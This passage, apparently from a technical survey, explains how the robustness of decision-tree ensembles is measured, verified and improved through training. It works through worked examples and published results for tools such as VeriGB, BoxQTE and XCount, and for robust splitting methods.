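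Because difficulty varies so much between inputs, it makes sense to try the fast methods first. An attack can quickly show that many inputs aren't robust, and a simple bound can prove that many others are. The exact search is then needed only for the rest. If it exceeds the time limit on an input, that input should be reported as undecided, since counting it as robust would make the result unsound.

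## From single inputs to a whole model

A proof of local robustness covers the ball around one reference input, but a model in use receives inputs far outside it. To describe the whole model, one can check many reference inputs and report the share that pass, or drop the reference input and set a requirement for the entire input space. The share is easier to compute, but it depends on which inputs one checks.

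### The robust share

Einziger and colleagues extend their definitions to a finite set of inputs A. A regressor is ρ-universally (ε, δ)-robust over A if it is (ε, δ)-robust at at least a fraction ρ of the inputs in A. For classifiers, the definition uses ε-robustness instead. Despite the word "universal", the definition covers only the inputs in A. In their experiments, they report the largest ρ that satisfies the definition, which is the fraction of inputs in A at which the model is robust. From here on, ρ denotes this fraction, called the robust share.

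Take five inputs to the three-tree example, with ε = 0.4 and δ = 2, and suppose we know their true labels:

| Input | Scores within reach | Score stays within 2 | Label stays the same | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 17 | yes | yes | negative |
| (4, 4) | 20 | yes | yes | positive |
| (5.3, 5) | 17, 21 | no | yes | negative |
| (7, 7) | 23 | yes | yes | positive |
| (7, 6) | 21, 23 | yes | no | positive |

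The robust share is 80 per cent for the score and 80 per cent for the label, but a different input fails in each case.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs at which the label is constant throughout the ball and correct. Here it is 60 per cent, because the model is robust but wrong at (4, 4). Robust accuracy can't exceed ρ or the ordinary accuracy, and it can't be lower than their sum minus 1. Both are 80 per cent in the example, so robust accuracy had to lie between 60 and 80 per cent.

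Exact checks sometimes run out of time. If a checker verifies a share v of the inputs, finds counterexamples for a share c and times out on a share t, then

v ≤ ρ ≤ v + t = 1 − c.

If the verifier proves 15 per cent of inputs robust, refutes 25 per cent and times out on the other 60 per cent, ρ could be anywhere from 15 to 75 per cent. Leaving out the timeouts gives 15/40, or 37.5 per cent, but this is a sound estimate of ρ only if the inputs that timed out are robust as often as the rest.

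### House prices

Einziger and colleagues published the first measurements of ρ together with the definition in 2019, using their solver-based tool VeriGB. In one experiment, they used data on about 22,000 house sales in King County in the United States, with 19 features per house. They trained boosted models with 50 to 500 trees of depth 3, 5, 8 or 10. All the models fitted the data about equally well, with an R² (the share of the variation in prices that the model explains) between 0.84 and 0.88.

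They then picked 200 sales at random and used VeriGB to check, for each one, whether changing six floor-area features by up to 160 square feet each could move the predicted price by more than $100,000. The share of robust sales fell as the number of trees grew and as the trees became deeper. The pattern was similar for all three learning rates they tried.

A likely reason is that the larger models had more thresholds without fitting the data much better, so each ball intersected more cells. No checks timed out below 500 trees, so timeouts can't explain the overall trend. At 500 trees, 16 per cent of the checks exceeded the ten-minute limit, so part of the last drop may come from houses whose checks didn't finish.

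### Handwritten digits

For classifiers, Einziger and colleagues used 200 images from the MNIST training set, 20 for each digit. These are the results when each pixel can change by one brightness level out of 256:

| Depth | Trees | Accuracy | Verified | Timed out | Refuted | Possible range of ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 87.9% | 16.5% | 0% | 83.5% | 16.5% |
| 3 | 50 | 92.4% | 24% | 0% | 76% | 24% |
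| 3 | 100 | 94.4% | 39.5% | 0.5% | 60% | 39.5–40% |
| 8 | 20 | 94.8% | 39.5% | 0% | 60.5% | 39.5% |
| 8 | 50 | 96.4% | 53.5% | 6% | 40.5% | 53.5–59.5% |
| 8 | 100 | 97.0% | 29% | 41.5% | 29.5% | 29–70.5% |
| 10 | 50 | 96.7% | 53% | 8.5% | 38.5% | 53–61.5% |
| 10 | 100 | 97.3% | 15% | 60% | 25% | 15–75% |

At depth 3, models with more trees were more robust, the opposite of the house-price pattern. The difference may lie in how well the models fitted. Twenty shallow trees classified only 87.9 per cent of the digits correctly, so the winning class probably had a small lead, which adding trees would have widened. The house-price models had no such improvement to gain. The ranges for 100 deeper trees are too wide to tell from the table whether robustness eventually falls for digits too.

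Five other models had nearly the same accuracy, between 95.6 and 95.8 per cent. VeriGB verified 53 per cent of the images for the model with 100 trees of depth 4, 52 per cent for 40 trees of depth 7, and 27.5 per cent for 18 trees of depth 20. Einziger and colleagues conclude that deeper trees make a model less robust. But the deeper models also had fewer trees, and at depth 3 the models with fewer trees were less robust, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

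The printed row for 50 trees of depth 3 and a change of up to 3 levels can't be right, because its shares, 24 per cent verified and 79 per cent refuted, add up to 103 per cent. At 5 levels, the same model has 21 per cent verified and 79 per cent refuted. The 24 was probably copied from the figure for one level.

The verified share sometimes rises with ε, although the true robust share can't. With 50 trees of depth 8, VeriGB verified 40 per cent of images at 3 levels and 42.5 per cent at 5. Timeouts can explain this, since fewer checks timed out at 5 levels. An image that is robust at 5 levels is also robust at 3, so if both runs used the same images, ρ at 3 levels is at least 42.5 per cent.

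The traffic-sign models were far more robust. VeriGB verified 78 to 88 per cent of 860 images, depending on the model, and timed out on about 1 per cent. Blank backgrounds may partly explain the difference. Most pixels in a digit image are exactly 0, and a tree that separates blank pixels from inked ones can have a threshold at 0.5, so raising a blank pixel by one level crosses it. Photographs of signs have few such pixels. Values of ρ for different kinds of data are therefore hard to compare, even at the same ε.

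A model's confidence is a poor substitute for checking its robustness. One model recognized a handwritten 1 with 95 per cent confidence, but after changes of at most 3 levels per pixel, it classified the image as a 7 with 90 per cent confidence.

### How much the share depends on the sample

A robust share near 50 per cent, measured on 200 random images, has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. A difference between 52 and 53 per cent therefore means little.

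In *Beyond Robustness*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021) raise a related objection. They show a small decision tree and two test sets with points in nearly the same places. Robust accuracy is 70 per cent on the first set and 40 per cent on the second, because more points in the second lie close to a threshold. Anyone who happened to sample the first set would think the tree much more robust than it is.

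To find out whether this happens with real data, they trained ensembles of seven trees on three datasets, with every feature scaled to between 0 and 1. They then made 100 synthetic test sets for each model by moving every test input to a random point within a small radius. They kept only test sets on which the model's accuracy stayed roughly the same. The attacker could change one feature, by up to 0.03 for diabetes, 0.07 for RNA and 0.15 for breast cancer. These are the results at the largest radius they tried:

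| Dataset and training | Radius | Robust accuracy, original set | Worst set | Best set | Accuracy, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, ordinary | 0.04 | 64.9% | 63.0% | 70.1% | 68.8–72.7% |
| Diabetes, robust | 0.04 | 71.4% | 67.5% | 73.4% | 70.8–74.7% |
| RNA, ordinary | 0.04 | 68.6% | 65.0% | 68.6% | 76.8–77.5% |
| RNA, robust | 0.04 | 71.4% | 70.3% | 72.3% | 75.2–76.1% |
| Breast cancer, ordinary | 0.08 | 92.6% | 90.4% | 96.3% | 93.3–97.0% |
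| Breast cancer, robust | 0.08 | 95.6% | 90.4% | 95.6% | 92.6–95.6% |

Robust accuracy varied more than accuracy in every row, partly because the experiment excluded test sets where accuracy changed much. For diabetes, the swings are also no larger than we would expect from sampling error. The figures move in steps of about 0.65 points, which suggests roughly 154 test inputs, and a share of 65 per cent measured on so few has a standard error of almost 4 points. A confidence interval would already have shown this uncertainty. The RNA test set is much larger, so sampling error can't account for the ordinary model's 3.6-point swing.

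### Resilience

As a remedy, Calzavara and colleagues propose a stricter property called resilience. A model is resilient at x if it labels x correctly, no allowed perturbation of x changes that label, and no allowed perturbation of any neighbour within a radius r of x changes the label the model gives that neighbour. The definition doesn't require the model to label the neighbours correctly, because their true labels are unknown.

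If the perturbations are all changes within ε and both distances are largest-coordinate distances, resilience is the same as robust accuracy with the larger bound r + ε. Any neighbour can be reached from x in steps shorter than ε. No step can change the label, so all the neighbours share the label of x. Every input within r + ε of x is within ε of some neighbour, so it has that label too. In the three-tree example, the label at (5, 5) is constant up to a distance of 0.8. With ε = 0.5, the model is resilient there for r = 0.2 (if the label is correct) but not for r = 0.4. An ordinary robustness checker can therefore decide resilience by using the bound r + ε.

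Calzavara and colleagues map the unstable part of the input space once and reuse the map for every test input. A single larger ball would have been too strict, because the attacker in their experiments could change only one feature. Their method first finds, for each tree, the boxes of inputs that an attack could push into a leaf with another label. The majority vote can change only where at least one tree's vote does, so these boxes contain every input where the ensemble is unstable. The method then splits the boxes and discards the pieces where the majority vote can't change. It can stop early and count all the remaining pieces as unstable, which gives a lower bound on resilience.

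For one tree of depth 5, trained to withstand attacks on the breast cancer data, robust accuracy was 94.1 per cent but resilience with r = 0.05 was 79.3 per cent. The resilience figure is exact because random sampling of neighbours found counterexamples for all the other inputs. For an ordinary ensemble of seven trees on the RNA data with r = 0.01, robust accuracy was 68.6 per cent and resilience was between 61.2 and 64.0 per cent. The method took seconds for 9 trees but about 16 minutes for 17, so it is far from handling a boosted model with hundreds of trees.

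The same map can turn a classifier into one that abstains, returning its usual label in the stable part of the space and "no reliable prediction" everywhere else. If two inputs within one allowed perturbation of each other both receive labels, the labels are the same.

### Requirements over the whole input space

A classifier that never abstains can't have this property unless it gives every input the same label. Suppose it gives two inputs u and v different labels, and a path through the input space joins them. We can choose points along the path, starting at u and ending at v, so that consecutive points are less than ε apart. Since u and v have different labels, some consecutive pair must too, and the classifier isn't ε-robust at either point in that pair.

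The argument works for any ε above 0, unless the space has gaps that no step of size ε can cross, for example when every feature is a whole number and ε is below 1. In the three-tree example, the label changes between (5.8, 5.8) and (5.81, 5.81) on the straight path from (5, 5) to (7, 7).

Zhao and colleagues use a weaker requirement from work on neural networks. Every input whose confidence exceeds a threshold κ must have the same label as every input within ε of it. The confidence is the probability the model assigns to its predicted label, so with two classes it is at least 0.5. In a smooth model, confidence falls to 0.5 at the boundary between the labels, so the confident inputs can all lie more than ε from it.

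A tree ensemble's output can jump from a confident negative label to a positive one, so even this requirement can fail for every ε. Suppose the log-odds of the positive class in the three-tree example are the score minus 22. A score of 19 then gives a negative label with 95 per cent confidence. When b is above 5.8, raising a past 5.6 takes the score from 19 to 23 and makes the label positive. The ensemble therefore fails with κ = 0.9, however small ε is. It passes with κ = 0.995, but only because no input's label reaches that level of confidence.

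One can also count a pair of nearby inputs as a violation only if their scores differ by more than a minimum gap G. A model with no violations is then (ε, δ)-robust at every input, with δ = G. For the three-tree example to be robust in this sense, G has to be at least 6 even for a tiny ε, because the cells with scores 17 and 23 meet at the corner (5.6, 5.8).

### Sensitivity to chosen features

Sometimes we want to know which features can change the decision, rather than how far they have to move. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, call an ensemble sensitive to a set of features if there are two inputs that differ only in those features, by any amount, and have different labels. If the features are protected characteristics such as race or gender, such a pair is evidence of one kind of unfairness.

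The basic definition counts every change of label equally, however small the change in probability, so the paper adds a required gap p. One input in the pair must have a positive-class probability of at least 0.5 + p, and the other at most 0.5 − p. In the paper's example, a two-tree model recommends television shows from three features. Changing the third feature from 14 to 17 can raise the score from −1.1 to 0.7, which takes the probability from 0.25 to 0.67. Changing the first from 6 to 8 can lower the score from 10.1 to −9.9, which takes the probability from almost 1 to almost 0. With p = 0.3, only the change in the first feature counts.

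Ahmad and colleagues prove that checking sensitivity is NP-hard even for a single feature and trees of depth 3. Like the earlier hardness proof for ensembles, theirs turns each clause of a 3-SAT problem into a tree, so that the score is positive only if every clause is true. They also add a clause that is true only if a new variable is true. Setting this variable to false always makes the score negative, so changing that one feature can alter the label only if some assignment satisfies all the original clauses. A fast test for sensitivity would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

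### Measuring the share of the space that fails

One sensitive pair shows that a requirement fails somewhere, but not how much of the input space the failure affects. Zhao and colleagues presented BoxQTE, a tool that measures this, in December 2025. Among all inputs with confidence above κ, it finds the fraction, by volume, whose label stays the same under every change within ε.

For a confident cell B and a cell B′ with the other label, the method extends B′ by ε on every side and intersects the result with B. Every input in this overlap fails, because a change of at most ε can move it into B′. The union of the overlaps for all such B′ is the failing part of B. A solver searches for the pairs with a nonempty overlap, so the tool doesn't have to try every pair.

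In the three-tree example, let both features run from 0 to 10 and take ε = 0.5. The failing inputs form a band around the positive cell with an area of 8.6 out of 100. With κ = 0.9, the only confident inputs are those whose feature a is between 4.5 and 5.6. They cover an area of 11, of which 2.35, or 21 per cent, fails. Raising κ increased the failing share because it removed far more passing inputs than failing ones.

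BoxQTE gives lower and upper bounds at any time during the search. Let T be the volume of the whole space, L the volume of the cells that it has found to have low confidence, D the volume of the confident cells that it has finished, and S the failing volume within those. The share that passes then lies between

(D − S)/(T − L) and (T − L − S)/(T − L).

The lower bound is the result if everything unfinished fails, and the upper bound is the result if it all passes. Suppose that in the example with κ = 0.9, BoxQTE has found all the low-confidence cells and finished only the cell with score 17. Then T − L = 11, D = 6.38 and S = 0.25, so the bounds are 56 and 98 per cent. The final answer is 79 per cent. The interval narrows as the tool finishes more of the confident cells and finds more of the low-confidence ones. Large confident cells narrow it most, so the tool processes those first.

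Zhao and colleagues tested BoxQTE on boosted models with 50 trees of depth 3, trained on five datasets about people, such as census and credit records. They checked 25 combinations of dataset and requirement, 20 for fairness and 5 for robustness. BoxQTE finished all 25 within the ten-minute limit, in 131 seconds on average. No other tool measured this for tree ensembles, so for comparison they adapted a neural network method that repeatedly halves the space until each piece passes. Its three versions finished 5, 9 and 6 of the 25. The robustness checks let each numerical feature change by a tenth of its range. BoxQTE took between 40 seconds and 9 minutes on each of these checks, and the adapted versions finished none of them.

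The results can also reveal rare failures. For a credit model, changing only the applicant's age altered the label in 0.04 per cent of the input space. BoxQTE measured this and sampled almost a million failing inputs in 32 seconds, while the best of four search tools found 1,930 in an hour. But a share of volume counts every combination of feature values equally, including combinations that no real person has, so it can differ greatly from the share of actual applicants affected. The number of cell pairs also grows exponentially with the size of the ensemble, and 50 trees of depth 3 is a small model.

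### Counting regions instead of volume

XCount, which Naik and colleagues presented in May 2026, counts the sensitive regions in the grid formed by all the thresholds in the ensemble. A region is sensitive if another region differs from it only in the chosen features, is at most d thresholds away, and has a score that differs by more than G. In their two-tree example, with d = 1 and G = 80, two of the nine regions are sensitive because their scores are −15 and 70 and one threshold separates them.

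In the three-tree example with feature a, d = 1 and G = 3, crossing a = 5.6 changes the score by 4, while crossing a = 4.5 changes it by exactly 3, which isn't enough to count as sensitive. So four of the six regions are sensitive, namely those next to a = 5.6.

A single decision diagram, a compact graph of every region's score, could give an exact count, but it quickly outgrows the available memory. XCount instead splits the task by the positions of the chosen features. In each subproblem, it fixes two positions at most d thresholds apart, removes the branches that neither can reach, and finds where the scores differ by more than G. A region can appear in several subproblems, so adding up the counts would count some regions more than once.

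To avoid this, XCount keeps a random sample of the sensitive regions, in which each region appears with the same probability q. Before sampling regions from a new subproblem, it removes from the sample every region that the subproblem also contains. If the sample grows too large, XCount halves q and discards about half of the sample. The sample size divided by q estimates the total, so 500 sampled regions with q = 1/64 would give an estimate of 32,000 sensitive regions.

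Naik and colleagues ran XCount on 3,194 problems from ten datasets, using ensembles of 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6 and allowing 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory per problem. XCount solved 1,552 problems, two general-purpose counting programs solved 721 and 579, and the single-diagram method solved 153. XCount solved more than twice as many problems as any other method, but it left more than half unsolved, even though d was only 1.

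The XCount paper suggests that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1 per cent of the input space. If XCount estimated that 0.8 per cent of the regions were sensitive, with a 10 per cent error margin, the true share would be 0.89 per cent or less with at least 90 per cent probability, and the model would pass. But limiting the number of sensitive regions would not limit the number of people whose decisions could change, because a region between two nearly equal thresholds counts as much as one that contains most of the applicants. In the three-tree example, the two regions with a between 4.5 and 5.6 make up a third of the count but only 11 per cent of the area when both features run from 0 to 10.

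## Training ensembles to withstand perturbations

Checking an ensemble shows how robust it is but doesn't make it more robust. Ordinary training often puts thresholds very close to training points, because it uses only which side of a threshold each point is on, not the point's distance from the threshold. Robust training accounts for ε while building the trees.

### How ε changes the choice of a split

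Most training algorithms build a tree from the root down. At each step they try every feature and every threshold midway between neighbouring training values, and keep the split that best separates the labels. A common measure of separation is information gain, the amount by which a split reduces uncertainty about the label. With two equally common labels, it ranges from 0 for a useless split to 1 for a perfect one.

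Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, replace this with a worst-case gain. A perturbation can push any training point within ε of the threshold to the other side, so they consider every way of assigning those points to the two sides and score the split by the lowest resulting gain.

Suppose six training points have the values 3.0, 3.5, 5.5, 5.7, 5.9 and 7.0 for feature a. The first three are labelled negative, the others are labelled positive, and ε is 0.4.

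| Threshold | Points within 0.4 | Ordinary gain | Worst-case gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.25 | 3.0, 3.5 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 4.5 | none | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 5.6 | 5.5, 5.7, 5.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 5.8 | 5.5, 5.7, 5.9 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 6.45 | none | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Ordinary training splits at 5.6, which separates the labels perfectly. But if the point at 5.5 moves up while those at 5.7 and 5.9 move down, each side has as many negatives as positives, and the split is useless. Robust training splits at 4.5, which mislabels the point at 5.5 but labels the other five correctly under every perturbation of up to 0.4. No model can do better, because the points at 5.5 and 5.7 have different labels and overlapping perturbation ranges.

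### Approximating the worst assignment

Three points near a threshold can be assigned to its two sides in 8 ways, and 30 points in more than a billion. Chen and colleagues note that finding the worst assignment is NP-hard in general, and training would have to do it for every candidate threshold, so they use two approximations.

A split has no information gain when the same share of each label falls below the threshold. Their method therefore chooses how many nearby points of each label to put below it so that the two shares are as close as possible. With a threshold of 5.6, it can put two of the three negatives and two of the three positives below. The result can overstate the worst-case gain, since a worse assignment may exist, but it can't understate it.

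Boosting libraries instead measure how much a split reduces the training loss. Suppose the six points have target values of 10 (the lower three) and 14 (the upper three), and the model so far predicts 12 for all of them. Ignoring regularization, a split reduces the squared error by

S₁²/n₁ + S₂²/n₂ − (S₁ + S₂)²/(n₁ + n₂),

where S₁ and S₂ are the sums of the remaining errors on the two sides and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of points. Chen and colleagues try only four assignments and keep the lowest result. At the threshold 5.6, these are:

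- Leave every point where it is: 24.
- Put all three nearby points above: 12.
- Put all three below: 4.8.
- Swap the nearby points on each side: 0.

Here the four cases include the true worst case, but in general they may not. Checking them adds only a constant amount of work per threshold, so the method runs inside XGBoost with a small change to the code that chooses splits.

Kantchelian and colleagues instead found counterexamples after each round of boosting and added them to the training data. Chen and colleagues suggest that this works poorly because counterexamples found late in training affect only the later trees, while the fragile early trees stay in the model. Robust splitting accounts for perturbations when building every tree, including the first.

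### Later methods

Gerlach and colleagues compared several training methods in 2025. They grew forests with Groot, a method by Vos and Verwer that makes the best choice at each split with little extra computation. They also tested forests and boosted models trained with the fast approximation by Chen and colleagues, called "robust forest" and "robust boosting" below. Robust Boost changes the boosting loss so that each new tree improves the robustness of the whole ensemble.

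Each entry gives median accuracy, then robust accuracy, in per cent:

| Dataset | Ordinary forest | Groot | Robust forest | Ordinary boosting | Robust boosting | Robust Boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 97, 86 | 97, 86 | 95, 88 | 93, 84 | 95, 87 | 94, 83 |
| Ionosphere | 92, 83 | 94, 92 | 94, 88 | 85, 80 | 91, 80 | 92, 90 |
| German credit | 73, 70 | 70, 69 | 74, 71 | 69, 66 | 73, 70 | 73, 72 |
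| Adult income | 85, 84 | 85, 84 | 85, 85 | 81, 81 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |
| Malware | 58, 41 | 59, 58 | 60, 57 | 56, 45 | 59, 46 | 60, 60 |
| Card fraud | 77, 10 | 77, 76 | 76, 73 | 76, 3 | 74, 41 | 78, 78 |
| Training time (s) | 0.04–0.6 | 0.4–3.2 | 0.15–4.1 | 0.1–2.2 | 0.2–14 | 11–2,823 |

Robust training made a large difference on the malware and fraud data but little on the wine, credit and income data. One reason for the small differences is that Gerlach and colleagues tuned every model's settings, including those of the ordinary models, for both accuracy and robust accuracy. For the robust methods, they also tuned the training ε, which need not equal the ε used in the test. So on some datasets, careful tuning of an ordinary forest may be enough.

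The fraud result needs some caution because it may depend heavily on how the forest is tuned. The test ε was meant to break about a tenth of an ordinary forest's correct predictions, but here it broke almost nine tenths of them. Equal accuracy and robust accuracy can also be a warning sign, because the two are equal for a model that always predicts the most common class. Gerlach and colleagues suspect that some of their boosted models leaned towards doing this.

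They recommend Groot and the robust forest as the most efficient to train. Robust Boost was about as robust but took up to 47 minutes. Treant, which repeatedly minimizes a worst-case loss to choose each split, took between 9 and 48 minutes on the three smallest datasets and usually ran out of time on the others. Including checking time reduces the advantage of the two fast methods somewhat, since their forests took 10 to 100 times longer to check than to train.

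### Keeping the prediction or keeping it correct

Robust splitting is meant to keep labels correct after a perturbation. A stricter approach requires every training point to keep its original prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. Requiring each point to stay in the same leaf is stricter still, because two leaves can have the same label. In a tree with one split whose two leaves have different labels, these last two requirements are identical.

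*Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts* (Justin, Aghaei and colleagues, 2023) compares the two aims on nine training points with one feature and ε = 1. A tree that predicts positive from 6 upwards labels all nine correctly, and perturbations can make it mislabel only the points at 5 and 6. The strict rule forbids this tree because the point at 5 can move to 6 and change its prediction. The best tree the rule allows splits at 2 and mislabels the three points at 3, 4 and 5 even before any perturbation.

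As ε grows, the strict rule eventually forbids every split. With one feature, a split needs a gap of more than 2ε between neighbouring training points; otherwise a perturbation of up to ε could move one of them across the split. In the earlier six-point example, the widest gap is 2, between 3.5 and 5.5, so at ε = 1 the rule allows only a tree with no splits, which misclassifies three of the six points.

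Yet a split at 4.5 gives five of the points the right label under every perturbation of up to 1. The split fails the strict rule only because the point at 5.5 can move to 4.5 and be labelled negative, which is its correct label. Protecting a wrong prediction doesn't improve accuracy under attack, so I would choose the looser aim unless a stable output matters for its own sake.

Justin and colleagues pursue the looser aim with a solver that searches over whole trees instead of choosing one split at a time. Their trees' worst-case accuracy was up to 12.48 per cent higher than that of ordinary optimal trees. But the method produces single trees. In the experiments, these had a depth of at most 5, and the solver often reached its two-hour limit.

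Their ε is also a budget that all the training points share. With a budget of 0.4, an attacker could push 5.5 and 5.7 across a threshold at 5.6 but would then have too little left to move 5.9 across it. A shared budget suits a change in how a survey collects its answers, where it is unlikely that every record shifts in the worst possible way. Local robustness allows each input its own perturbation of up to ε, so a shared budget doesn't suit it.

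### Ensembles that are easy to check

Robust splitting doesn't make the finished ensemble easy to check. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* restricts training to models that meet the large-spread condition, which requires the thresholds different trees use for the same feature to be more than 2ε apart, as described earlier.

A feature can move only within an interval of length 2ε, so it can't reach thresholds in two different trees. Perturbations that affect different trees therefore change different features and can be combined without undoing each other. This removes the conflicts between trees that make checking robustness hard in general. For a majority vote, sorting the trees by the smallest perturbation that flips each one is then enough, and the running time grows as N + m log m for N nodes and m trees.

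In the three-tree example, the thresholds on a are 4.5 and 5.6, so the condition holds for every ε below 0.55. At (5.2, 5.5) with ε = 0.5, the highest reachable leaves in the three trees are 14, 5 and 4. Their sum, 23, is the exact maximum, which occurs at points such as (5.7, 5.9). The condition fails at ε = 1, which is why adding the trees' highest reachable leaves at (5, 5) overstated the maximum.

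*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* applies the same idea to boosting. Under the largest-coordinate distance, a combined perturbation is only as large as its largest part, so one perturbation can push every tree to its worst leaf at once. The checker finds that leaf in each tree and adds up the resulting changes in output, which takes time proportional to the number of nodes. For distances that add up changes across features, checking is still a knapsack problem.

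Ordinary training rarely satisfies the condition, because trees tend to reuse the same thresholds on a few important features. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* reports that even two trees from a standard forest violated it in tests. Its training method starts with a forest several times larger than needed and builds the new ensemble from it one tree at a time, preferring trees with the fewest conflicts. It pushes conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts and drops a tree if this fails. In the boosted version, each new tree cannot use thresholds too close to those in earlier trees.

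Both methods can limit how many trees test features. If features range from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, at most ten trees can test any one feature, so a model with four features can have at most 40 trees that contain tests. The condition also depends on the ε chosen before training, and a larger ε may bring the conflicts back.

The cost in accuracy depends on the data. These are the results for forests of 101 trees of depth 6, at the largest ε tested on each dataset:

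| Dataset | ε | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robust accuracy, ordinary | Robust accuracy, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images | 0.015 | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.015 | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
| Malware | 0.015 | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Web spam | 0.0006 | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

On the digits data, the condition made the model much more robust without reducing accuracy. On the web spam data, it lowered accuracy by 9 points and raised robust accuracy by only 1, so the main benefit there is faster checking. With 25 trees of depth 4, accuracy never fell by more than 2 points.

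The results for the ordinary forests are ranges because the tool silva didn't finish some checks within a second. Even with ten minutes per image, silva couldn't decide 166 of the digit images, while the checker for large-spread forests decided the whole test set in 129 seconds. For boosted models, *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* reports speedups of up to two orders of magnitude and describes the accuracy as sufficient for practical use.

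### What robustness costs in accuracy

Chen and colleagues measured both sides of the trade for boosted models with robust splitting. For five of the datasets, they could compute the minimal perturbation exactly, averaged over correctly classified inputs:

| Dataset | Training ε | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust | Minimal perturbation, ordinary | Minimal perturbation, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
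| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.3 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0.064 | 0.315 |
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 96.4% | 97.8% | 0.201 | 0.406 |
| Diabetes | 0.2 | 77.3% | 78.6% | 0.047 | 0.114 |
| ijcnn1 | 0.1 | 98.0% | 95.9% | 0.031 | 0.037 |
| RNA | 0.2 | 96.5% | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.054 |

The loss of accuracy ranges from almost nothing for the digits to 8.5 points for RNA, where the perturbation needed to change a label grew by only about 60 per cent. The gains in accuracy for breast cancer and diabetes are two test inputs each, so they are probably noise. On larger datasets without exact figures, accuracy fell from 87.7 to 84.7 per cent for forest cover and from 76.0 to 70.9 per cent for the Higgs boson data. Some robust models needed deeper trees than the ordinary ones to reach comparable accuracy, so the table may understate the loss for models of equal size.

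Training with a given ε doesn't guarantee robustness at that ε. The RNA model was trained with ε = 0.2, but on average a perturbation of 0.054 was enough to change its predicted label. Robust splitting discourages thresholds near training points but doesn't forbid them, and it evaluates each split separately from the rest of the ensemble, so the finished model's robustness still needs to be checked.

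### Regressors and the tolerance δ

Chen and colleagues' boosting method accepts any convex loss, including squared error, so it can train a regressor for a chosen ε. However, their experiments cover only classifiers, and the method does not use δ.

This can lead to the wrong split. With targets of 10 and 14 in the six-point example, a split at 5.6 fits every point exactly, and crossing it changes the output by 4. If δ is 5, this change is acceptable and the tree is robust everywhere. Robust splitting still gives the split at 5.6 a worst-case value of 0 and chooses 4.5, which fits the data less well. The method can also make the opposite error. Because it sums the loss over all the points, a split that lets a few outputs jump by far more than δ can still score well.

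One can instead train several models with different settings and use δ to choose between them, comparing how many held-out inputs satisfy (ε, δ)-robustness. Large-spread boosted models are convenient for this because their checker, though designed for classifiers, works on the score. It can add up the largest rise in each tree, and separately the largest fall, in linear time, and the larger total is the exact worst-case change δ*(ε). In the three-tree example with ε = 0.5, the score at (5.2, 5.5) can rise by 6 and can't fall, so the model is robust there for any δ of at least 6.

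## Allowing a small probability of failure

Strict robustness fails at an input if any perturbation within ε breaks the tolerance, however unlikely that perturbation is. At (5, 5) in the three-tree example, with ε = 1 and δ = 5, the tolerance breaks only in the corner where a is above 5.6 and b is above 5.8. An attacker would aim for that corner, but sensor noise would rarely move the input there. Probabilistic robustness allows some perturbations to break the tolerance, as long as the probability of such a perturbation stays within a set limit.

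### The probabilistic definition

Let D be a distribution of perturbed inputs around x. A regressor f is probabilistically robust at x, with tolerance δ and permitted failure probability η, if an input x′ drawn from D satisfies

P(|f(x′) − f(x)| > δ) ≤ η.

For a classifier C, the condition is

P(C(x′) ≠ C(x)) ≤ η.

The left-hand side of each condition is the failure probability. The perturbation bound ε enters through D, which often covers exactly the ball of radius ε.

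The simplest choice for D is the uniform distribution over the ball. At (5, 5) with ε = 1, both features then vary independently between 4 and 6. Feature a is at most 4.5 with probability 0.25, between 4.5 and 5.6 with probability 0.55, and above 5.6 with probability 0.2. Feature b is at most 5.8 with probability 0.9. Multiplying these gives the probability of each score:

| Score | Change | Calculation | Probability | Probability of a larger change |
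|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0 | 0.55 × 0.9 | 0.495 | 0.505 |
| 19 | 2 | 0.55 × 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.25 × 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| 21 | 4 | 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.045 |
| 22 | 5 | 0.25 × 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.02 |
| 23 | 6 | 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.02 | 0 |

The last column is the failure probability when δ equals the change in that row. At δ = 5 the ensemble is not strictly robust, but it fails with probability 0.02, so it is probabilistically robust for any η of 0.02 or more. The label becomes positive only at a score of 23, so 0.02 is also the probability that the label flips.

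We can also fix η and find the smallest tolerance that passes. With η = 0.05, that tolerance is 4, whereas strict robustness needs 6.

*Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (Scher and Trügler, 2022) proposes a measure of this kind for single predictions, and reports 1 minus the failure probability. In its hypothetical example, an insurer's model rejects an applicant, who disputes the decision. The insurer would like to show that the model would have given the same answer if the applicant's details had been slightly different, and might send the least stable cases to a human.

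For regressors, the definition treats a change above the threshold as a failure and a change below it as harmless, but it doesn't cover a change exactly equal to the threshold. This gap rarely matters for a smooth model, but a tree ensemble's score moves in jumps, so a change of one exact size can have a large probability. At δ = 3 in the example, the failure probability is 0.225 if a change of exactly 3 is harmless and 0.45 if it is a failure.

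### Setting η to zero

With η = 0 and uniform noise, the probabilistic definition is almost the same as the strict one. If the ball's overlap with a cell has positive volume, noise lands there with positive probability, so a cell that breaks the tolerance also breaks the probabilistic condition.

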